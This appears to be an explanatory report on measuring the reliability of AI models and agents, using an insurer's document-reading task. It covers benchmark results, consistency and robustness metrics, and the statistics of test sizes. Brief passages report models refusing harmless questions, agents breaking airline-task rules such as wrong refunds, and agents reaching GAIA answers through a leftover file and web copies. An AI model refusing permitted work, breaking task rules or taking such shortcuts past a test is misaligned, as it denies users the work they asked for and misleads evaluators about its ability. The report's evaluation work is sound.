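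About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). In 8% of cases they answered a familiar riddle instead of the altered one they were given. A language model labelled the causes, but a second one assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. People did worst on prompts about mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, the opposite of the models, so what a clerk finds easy is a poor guide to what the insurer can hand over to a model. Reading text in images, which is the insurer's whole task, was among the models' weakest skills and among the easiest for people.

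Extra reasoning helped much more on text tasks than on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. Changing the same setting lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score from 92.4% to 74.3%. A reliability figure for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore means little unless the report gives the effort setting, which is part of the system under test.

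Failing one prompt only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others in the family. This suggests that many of the failures come from particular prompts rather than the skill they share. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with failures on 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in total. So an insurer that bought two manufacturers' products to check each other would get less protection than their separate error rates imply.

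The exam counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of runs, and its score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals counted as correct. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model should not refuse such harmless questions. But when a model refuses, the insurer can send the document to a clerk, which costs much less than an unnoticed misreading, so the insurer's own test should record refusals and misreadings separately.

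### What follows from keeping only prompts that models had failed

Each prompt was included only if at least one model on the panel got it wrong, so the scores don't estimate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers write 10,000 everyday questions, and a new model always fails 20 of them. The researchers keep only the 200 questions that a panel of older models got wrong, and these happen to include all 20. The new model scores 90% on the exam but would score 99.8% on all 10,000 questions. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their set is not a uniform sample of everyday queries. The set also has no operational profile, so nobody can convert 92.4% into an error rate for a product.

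Selecting prompts this way also lowers the scores of the models on the panel. If a panel model failed a prompt through bad luck during selection, that prompt counts against it in the test, but a model that did well by luck gets no matching benefit, because the easy prompts were left out. The panel models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 51.7% and 43.6% on family pass^4. Part of the gap between them and today's leading models is real progress, and part comes from the selection. None of the 18 models in the main comparison was on the panel, which makes their scores easier to compare with each other.

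The models may still not be on equal terms. Of the seven models on the panel, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the exam will contain more of Google's and Anthropic's weak spots than OpenAI's, because more of their models helped determine which prompts were included. OpenAI's models take three of the top four places, which they may well deserve, but Kelly and colleagues did not test how the ranking would change with a different panel. They did consider whether Google's models might benefit because Gemini generated most of the pictures and also graded the answers, and saw no systematic advantage for those models on prompts with images.

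The selection is sensible for finding weaknesses, because a random sample of easy questions would produce too few failures for an evaluator to learn much from. The insurer could build a similar set from documents that earlier software misread and use it to check each new version, as long as it estimated the error rate from a separate random sample.

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two task sets, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA, as they used it, has 165 research questions that can require web browsing, files and code. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They ran each task five times unchanged, then ran the tasks again with reworded instructions, simulated faults and changed data formats. From these runs they computed twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of how well an agent's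 stated confidence predicts its success, and two of rule-breaking and its severity.

Outcome consistency is the simplest. If p is the share of runs on a task that succeed, the score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest when successes and failures are equally common.

| Successes in 5 runs | Accuracy on the task | Outcome consistency |
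|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails scores as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way so that it would not simply repeat accuracy, and because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is easier to work around than one that fails different tasks each time. But the score is useless on its own. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy had the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as an agent with 73.3% accuracy, and the insurer would not call the first agent reliable.

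The formula has changed since the preprint. The original version gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, even when four of them succeeded. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public leaderboard. Scores from the preprint and the final paper are therefore not comparable. The corrected formula still gives erratic agents slightly too high a score when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time will score 0.2 on average over five runs instead of 0, because chance often produces lopsided results.

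Two other metrics compare the steps an agent takes in different runs. One compares how often it uses each type of action. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the average from 1. Agents tended to choose similar actions but in varying order. The fourth metric measures how much the use of resources such as time and cost varies between runs. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean, averages these ratios, and converts the average x into a score of e^(−x), so an agent whose resource use never varies scores 1.

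The metrics about steps are poorly suited to an evaluation that doesn't prescribe a system's design. They require a log of the agent's actions, which a manufacturer may not provide, and they penalise a system that reaches the right answer in several good ways. Rabanser and colleagues say that users can leave them out. An insurer that has to explain its decisions to an auditor might want them, but one that only needs correct readings could leave them out.

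### Robustness

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under ordinary ones:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1

If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to rewording is 0.9, the ratio of the two accuracies. A fall from 20% to 18% also gives 0.9, so the ratio should be reported with the accuracy on the original instructions.

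Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. They differed much more when the instructions were reworded, although a competent reader would have understood all the versions the same way. The tests may not have been equally hard, however. The software introduced a fault into 20% of the agents' calls to tools. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. If the real software works the same way, agents had to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

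An evaluator comparing different designs also has to choose changes that apply to every system. Rewording the instructions is a fair test of a language model, but the insurer's pipeline takes no instructions in words. A scan tilted by two degrees, a different file format or a form with its boxes in a new order would test both products.

### Severity

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, for how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm results. On τ-bench, for example, an agent must not refund the wrong amount or open an account without checking the customer's identity. A language model read the record of each run, looked for violations and rated them. The worst violation in a task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is then

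1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and the confidence component. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. If an agent behaves well on 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic on the other 1%, its safety score is 0.99, and including that in the average would make the agent look more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a separate hard limit.

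However, the safety score is itself an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. A buyer needs the two parts separately, and preferably a count of violations at each level of severity. In the study, recent models broke rules less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

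### Results by manufacturer

The three manufacturers' models had similar overall scores, and Rabanser and colleagues describe the slow progress as an industry-wide plateau. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, adds that Anthropic's models were ahead in some cases. For example, Claude models' confidence estimates matched their results best. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on the harder GAIA tasks than on the easy ones, and most models' costs became less predictable as tasks got harder. The most capable model from each company also had the best record of following the rules.

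These comparisons are dated. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and May. The leaderboard had no results for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, or for any Claude model after Opus 4.7.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' central claim is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, but this follows partly from how they measure reliability. They designed their metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, and sometimes it lowers them. If an agent used to fail a task on all five runs and now succeeds on three, its accuracy on that task has risen by 60 percentage points, but its outcome consistency has dropped from 1 to 0.04. Most users would prefer the new agent, at least where a failure does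 little harm.

Accuracy and overall reliability rise together across the leaderboard's 15 agents, with a correlation of about 0.92, but ten more points of accuracy go with only about 0.03 more reliability. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has a reliability of 0.69, and the top-ranked one, at 74.6%, has 0.87. About three quarters of that difference comes from the confidence component. Robustness rose from 0.92 to 0.94 and had little room to go higher. It is hard to say that reliability is rising more slowly than accuracy, because the two start at different points on scales that mean different things.

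Pass^k gives the opposite result. On Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on the panel, scores 87.2% on single tries and 54.2% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8% and 92.4%. Accuracy rose by about 11 points and reliability by 38. The larger rise in reliability is also partly an effect of the metric, since a product of 16 probabilities climbs steeply as each one approaches 1. Neither result establishes a general law about how fast reliability improves.

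Under the classical definition of software reliability, accuracy on a representative sample of tasks is an estimate of reliability, so there could be no gap between the two. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will be given or under what conditions. That objection is fair for a general assistant, but the insurer can specify all three for its documents. Accuracy in each region therefore remains the insurer's main figure, and consistency and robustness help to explain it.

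Measured reliability also depends on the task set. It improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On GAIA, agents with 25.7% and 76.2% accuracy both had an overall reliability of 0.82. τ-bench has 26 usable tasks, so each counts for almost 4% of the score. Removing its 24 faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved the confidence scores of nearly all agents, since an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the same research group submitted to the US standards agency, warns that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

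Before the final version, the team also found problems with the surrounding software. Agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file left in their working directory and through copies on the web. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet. The consistency formula would have counted such failures in the agents' favour.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that they could be wrong in several ways. Their choice of metrics was partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Unpredictable failures might also stop mattering once they are rare enough. They thought this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work, and doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach it. They also didn't expect reliability to keep improving in a straight line, because going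 from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If it did, the trend in their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

The age of the models is probably the biggest limitation now. GPT-5.5 was among the newest in the study, and on Humanity's First Exam it completes 51.7% of families without a mistake, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Selection exaggerates that difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. The exam consists of single questions, so it doesn't measure whether agents have improved as much on long tasks with tools.

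Despite these doubts, the leaderboard supports the narrower claim that accuracy does not determine how a system fails. One agent has 50.3% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.80, and another has 52.8% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.73, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy would choose the less reliable agent.

### Repeated trials on the insurer's documents

The insurer can use these ideas without all twelve metrics. Suppose the evaluator has a system read each of 200 handwritten documents five times, each time in a new session so that it cannot reuse an earlier answer. The system should run with the settings the insurer will use. Rabanser and colleagues minimised the randomness in the models' outputs where they could, and note that this may overstate how consistent agents are in normal use.

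Suppose the system reads 170 documents correctly every time, misreads 12 every time and gives mixed results on 18. The evaluator checks the 12 for features that a clerk could recognise in advance, such as faded ink or old forms. Having the system read each document twice would expose some of the 18, because the two results would differ. The evaluator then repeats the test with tilted scans and other changes that happen in the insurer's post room, and sorts the errors by severity.

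This makes 1,000 runs on 200 documents before any of the changes. The extra runs show how consistently the system handles those documents, but give very little evidence about how it handles other handwriting.

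## How many trials a reliability claim needs

A system that reads 200 documents without a mistake may still misread far more than the insurer's limit of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator can calculate before the test how many documents it needs to include.

### Tests without failures

Suppose a system misreads each document with the same probability p, whatever happened on the others. It then reads n documents without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

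(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Two hundred clean documents give a bound of about 1.5%, which is 15 times the insurer's limit. Lowering the bound to that limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean documents.

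The 95% means that a system that misreads at least 1 document in 1,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be below that limit, because that probability also depends on how many of the systems tested are bad.

If the insurer wants the same assurance for each region separately, it needs 2,995 documents from each, or about 60,000 for twenty regions. Each region's test would still have its own 5% risk of a wrong pass, so if all twenty regions were exactly at the limit, one would pass on average. To keep the total risk of any wrong pass below 5%, the evaluator can allow each region a twentieth of that risk, which raises the requirement to 5,989 documents per region and about 120,000 overall.

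Testing the insurer's four regions requires 11,980 documents. About 500 low-resolution handwritten documents arrive each month, so collecting enough of them would take six months. A looser limit of 1 in 100 for that region would require 299 documents, which would take less than three weeks to collect.

The answer key also has to be more accurate than the system. If clerks mistype 1 document in 500, a test of 2,995 documents will contain about six apparent misreadings that are really the clerks' mistakes.

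### When the system makes a mistake

One failure doesn't show that a system is over the limit, but it raises the number of documents needed to support the claim. The table gives the test size at which each result supports the claim with 95% confidence.

| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

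A single misreading in 2,995 documents raises the upper bound from 1 to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the evaluator responds by adding documents until the total reaches 4,742, a system exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Letting a manufacturer retake the test is worse, because with ten attempts at the failure-free test, the same system would pass at least once about 40% of the time. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of documents and the number of permitted failures in advance.

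The failure-free test needs the fewest documents, but it rejects many good systems. A system that misreads 1 document in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs to test about 19,400 documents and allow up to 12 misreadings. An insurer that runs only the smaller test will probably turn away products that are reliable enough for it.

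### How many miles show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock used the same arithmetic to argue against relying on road tests in *Driving to Safety*, a well-known 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

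Harder versions of the problem require even more driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, or 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

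Their figures for less serious events were much lower. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the human rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020. Google's programme had covered only about 1.3 million by 2015.

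Commercial fleets can collect more miles because they are larger and keep driving. Three thousand cars at RAND's pace would cover 275 million miles in five months and 11 billion in 17 years. The miles needed also depend on the size of the improvement. A fleet with half the human rates of injury and death would need about 25 million miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement in injuries, and about 1.8 billion for deaths. Fleet data can therefore settle questions about injuries long before questions about deaths. A low injury rate is some evidence of a low death rate, but software that avoids ordinary collisions might still have a rare, lethal fault.

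The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock note that many injuries go unreported and that the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They used national averages because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere. A robotaxi that stays within one city needs a benchmark based on human driving on that city's roads.

Most of this evidence comes after the cars are in use, too late to inform the decision to release them. One answer is to release them in stages. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company limits early exposure and each period of safe driving supports a stronger prediction about the next one.

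### Adding evidence from before the test

The failure-free calculation ignores anything known about the system before the test. Bayesian inference instead starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. But when failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate.

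Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε, and a floor that no real system could beat. Many different priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion and uses that. For a test of n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is below a limit p is then at least

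θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the worst case, all the assessor's confidence is exactly at the goal and all the doubt is just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

Suppose the insurer's limit is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. The number of clean documents needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on θ.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean documents needed |
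|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The classical test needs 2,995 trials, so prior evidence can shorten the test or lengthen it. For cars with a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 90% prior confidence in meeting the goal reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% confidence raises it to 476 million. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor has given no prior reason to believe that it is.

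A single failure greatly increases the mileage this method requires. For a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles and 90% prior confidence, the fleet needs 3.88 billion miles if there is one death, compared with about 186 million if there are none. After a death, the least favourable prior is one under which a system that met the goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that the system did not meet it. The result also depends on the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles. With a floor of one in 10^12, the requirement would drop to about 2.2 billion miles. Nobody can measure either floor by driving, so an assessor should show how much the required mileage changes with the floor.

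People disagree most about where θ should come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, formal checks of simple safety mechanisms that contain no machine learning, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that strong prior confidence could make road testing feasible. But it considers data from earlier software versions unlikely to provide that confidence for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work.

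If the insurer assumes 90% confidence without good reason and tests only 830 documents, a system exactly at the limit has a 44% chance of passing, compared with 5% in the classical test. Using a uniform prior to avoid choosing one is also an assumption. It treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which implies a 99.9% chance that the system misreads more than 1 document in 1,000. An insurer that had seen ten similar products do better would have good reason to reject that prior.

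Prior evidence also makes it harder to compare products without regard to their design. The pipeline's hand-written rules for dates and sums are easy to verify, while the single large model has nothing comparable, so an assessor might give the pipeline a shorter test. That could be reasonable when the insurer is deciding whether to accept one product, but when it compares manufacturers, it should give both products the same test and report any conclusion that uses prior evidence separately.

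A cautious assumption in one part of the calculation doesn't guarantee a cautious result. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, can be too optimistic for another, such as confidence in a limit. Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with the data. They use the example of a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a driverless car and can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, even an attempt to use it conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

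### More questions or more runs

The calculations so far count each document once. Evaluators of language models often run the same questions several times and may mistakenly count every run as a trial.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues separate two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of questions that the test questions resemble. The insurer needs to know generalized accuracy, because it will never again receive exactly the documents in its test.

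Measured accuracy varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder for the model than others, and the model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the evaluator draws m questions at random and runs each r times, the variance of the measured accuracy, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is

B/m + W/(m × r)

where B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between runs of one question. More runs shrink only the second term. More questions shrink both.

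The two systems from the previous section are the extreme cases. System A's results vary only between questions, because it always misreads the same fifth of documents. System B has an 80% chance of being right on every attempt, so all its variation is between runs. The table shows the standard error (the typical distance between measured and true accuracy) in percentage points.

| Test | System A | System B |
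|---|---|---|
| 200 documents, one run each | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 documents, five runs each | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 documents, one run each | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For a fixed total number of runs, new documents are never worse than repeats, and for a consistent system the repeats add nothing. The same applies to the rule of three. If a system reads 599 documents five times each without error, the evaluator has 2,995 clean runs. But if the system behaves like System A, these count as only 599 trials and support a limit of about 5 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Repeats are still worthwhile for measuring consistency, or when labelling a new document costs much more than rerunning an old one.

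Keller and colleagues recommend an established technique for separating the two kinds of variation, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers question q correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b_q

where a is the model's general ability and b_q is an adjustment for that question. The evaluator doesn't treat the adjustments as unrelated numbers but assumes that they come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates how wide it is. A wide curve means large differences between questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the same device, with an adjustment for every prompt, because each prompt appears many times under different conditions.

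Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which contains science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that the margins of error on GPQA-Diamond are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the questions in the test but not on the wider population. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its model did better on the benchmark, and a buyer would still lack good evidence that it does better on similar questions. (Paired tests, which compare two systems question by question, can detect smaller differences.)

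The mixed model gave similar estimates to simple averages, but with narrower margins. It also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. The tested models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one asking questions about small tables of data and the other asking whether logical arguments were valid. On the tables, models tended to answer each question consistently, but their results varied more from question to question. They were less consistent on each question about the arguments. An evaluator with money for more testing would do best to spend it mainly on new questions for the tables, whereas extra runs would help more with the arguments.

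The narrower margins depend on assumptions, as NIST acknowledges, though evaluators can check some of them. The margins are probably least trustworthy at the insurer's level of reliability. If a system misreads only two or three documents in a test, the data contain almost no information about how many very difficult documents exist, so that estimate comes from the assumed bell curve, which the failure-free test doesn't require.

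### Pooling evidence across domains

Twenty regions need 60,000 documents only if the evaluator treats the results in each region as irrelevant to the others. A system that reads printed English and French well will probably read printed Spanish well too. *HIP-LLM* (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models; Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to use such connections.

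Within each domain of their hierarchy, such as coding, the method assumes that success rates in the subdomains cluster around a shared average μ. A second number, ν, says how tightly they cluster. If a system succeeds on C of N tasks in one subdomain, the estimate for given values of μ and ν is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

This works as if the evaluator had added ν imaginary tasks with the average success rate, μ. If a system reads 21 of 25 low-resolution handwritten documents correctly (84%), and μ is 95% and ν is 25, the estimate rises to 89.5%. With 2,500 documents instead of 25, the same imaginary tasks would barely change the estimate. The model estimates μ and ν from all the subdomains together, then weights the results by the operational profile.

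This example also shows the main danger of pooling, which is that it pulls the estimate for an unusually bad region towards the average, when the insurer most needs to know about its worst region. If regions differ widely, the data should favour a small ν and therefore little pooling, but a domain with only two or three regions provides little evidence about ν. Pooling is safer for planning where to test next than as a replacement for testing on documents from a region that looks weak.

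"Imprecise" in the name refers to the prior. The assessor gives a range of priors instead of one, for example that average reliability is between 80% and 90%, with a weight equal to 30 to 100 earlier observations. The assessor then repeats the calculation across the range and reports the lowest and highest results. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses. If the assessor's prior is equivalent to between one and three earlier heads and between one and three earlier tails, the estimated probability of heads lies between 0.29 and 0.43. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which omits the extreme combinations.) If the range is wide, the buyer knows that the conclusion depends on opinion as well as data.

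The method also accounts for uncertainty about the failure rate when estimating the chance of a run of tasks without failure. For example, with a uniform prior and 2,995 clean documents, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is about 75%.

The idea is sound, but the published experiments support it only weakly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. Their accuracy table gives GPT-4o 55% on one reading benchmark. With their weights, that implies about 68% overall, but the text reports 80% to 87% for all four models and ranks GPT-4o second. In a simulation with a known reliability of 58.6% and small samples, the method's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had the correct usage shares. A simpler model that treated every subdomain separately gave 57.8%.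 For larger samples, the table lists central estimates below the method's own 90% interval, which is impossible. The researchers called the method "more accurate" than existing approaches in their 2025 preprint and "more nuanced" in the journal version, which is closer to what the results support.

### When the numbers stop applying

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, or that the evaluator has modelled the connections between them. But documents often come in groups. Suppose the 2,995 documents came from about 300 customers who each sent ten. A system that can read a customer's handwriting once will probably read it again, so nine more documents from that customer add less evidence than nine from different customers. Statisticians approximate the equivalent number of independent documents by dividing the total by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the size of each group and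 ρ is the correlation within it. With g = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,995 documents count as about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to about 5.5 in 1,000. If the test produces no failures, the evaluator can't detect this correlation from the results, because there are no failures to check for grouping.

Trials can also affect one another directly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by letting the chance of failure differ immediately after a failure. If an agent remembers earlier work, the evaluator can reset it between tasks, provided that the insurer will do the same in use. Otherwise, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest counting a whole session as one trial, which makes independence more plausible but means that even a session of a thousand steps adds only one trial.

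After a software update, an assessor has to decide how much the old evidence still counts. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support their claim given 90% prior confidence, and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the original version needed because the assessor had strong direct grounds for confidence in the old version, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when the car moves to another city. A manufacturer's promise of "only minor changes" therefore gives the insurer little assurance without evidence about how often such changes have made the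 manufacturer's earlier products worse.

The pattern of use can change even when the software does not. If the evaluator draws 2,995 documents in proportion to the insurer's current mix, only about 150 will be low-resolution handwriting. A test with no failures supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the mix as a whole, but only about 2 in 100 for low-resolution handwriting. If a new mobile app doubled the share of such documents, the result would no longer support the overall limit, even though nobody had seen the system fail.

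## Finding the kinds of task on which a system fails

The insurer could guess that handwriting would cause trouble, so the evaluator tested it separately. But often nobody knows beforehand which documents a system will misread, and the evaluator has to work out from the system's behaviour where it is reliable and where it isn't. There are four main ways to do this: scoring the system on kinds of task fixed in advance, looking for what its failures have in common, using each result to choose the next test, and predicting success from what each task demands.

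### Scoring regions fixed in advance

The simplest method starts with a list of regions and a sample of documents from each, and estimates the error rate in each region, with its uncertainty. Suppose the insurer allows 1 misreading in 100, and the evaluator calculates 95% lower and upper bounds on each error rate.

| Region | Misread | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, clear | 0 of 400 | 0% | 0.7% | Within the limit |
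| Printed, low resolution | 2 of 200 | 0.2% | 3.1% | Undecided |
| Handwritten, low resolution | 8 of 100 | 4% | 14% | Over the limit |

The evaluator classifies a region as within the limit only if its upper bound is within the limit, and as over the limit only if its lower bound is over it. Any other region needs more documents. Because the regions don't depend on any product's results, the evaluator can use the same list of regions for every manufacturer.

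The method fails when a region contains a smaller, more error-prone one that nobody listed. Suppose customers wrote 5% of the clear handwritten documents in pencil, and the system misreads a fifth of those but none of the rest. The region's error rate is 1%, which looks like a low risk spread evenly across the region. To expose the problem, someone would have to think of testing the pencil documents separately.

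### Looking for what the failures have in common

Slice discovery starts from test results instead of a list of regions. A slice is a group of inputs that share a feature, such as photographs taken at night. A slice discovery algorithm takes a system and a set of test cases with known answers, and returns slices on which the system fails unusually often. The algorithms that *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluates don't need anyone to predict which types of input cause failures, so they might find the pencil.

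The insurer's evaluator would run the system on several thousand documents and mark each reading right or wrong. A separate network would then turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar documents. Any network can produce the embeddings, so the evaluator needs no access to the inside of the system under test. An algorithm would group documents with similar embeddings, favouring groups with many errors, and a person would look at each group and try to say what its members have in common. *Domino* (2022), a well-known algorithm of this kind for images, uses embeddings that cover both pictures and text.

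In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), a useful slice must have an error rate that exceeds the overall rate by a chosen margin, and its members must be as coherent as possible. Without the second condition, an algorithm could put every misread document into one group with a 100% error rate, and nobody could tell whether the next document belonged to it. The test cases should also be new to the system. The paper notes that deep learning models usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few errors they make on it are a poor guide to errors elsewhere. Outside evaluators rarely know what a manufacturer trained on, so recently arrived documents are the safest choice.

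The embedding limits what the algorithm can find. If the embedding represents layout and language but not the writing instrument, the algorithm will scatter pencilled letters among many groups.

A more serious problem is that a group's description may also fit many cases the system handles well. Suppose a group contains 20 letters in blue ink, many of them misread, and the evaluator reports that the system often misreads blue ink. The archive may contain 500 other letters in blue ink that the system reads well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models that do badly on a discovered slice often do no worse on the complete set of cases that fit its description. It treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and presents a tool for the next step, finding all the examples that match a stated criterion.

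Slice discovery also needs enough failures to form a pattern. A system that misreads 1 document in 1,000 will produce only about three failures in 3,000 documents, which is too few.

### Choosing each test from the last result

An adaptive search finds failures faster by using each result to choose the next test. The evaluator needs test cases that can be varied, usually in a simulator, and a measure of how close the system came to failing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2020) reviews such methods for cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines. It distinguishes three aims: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

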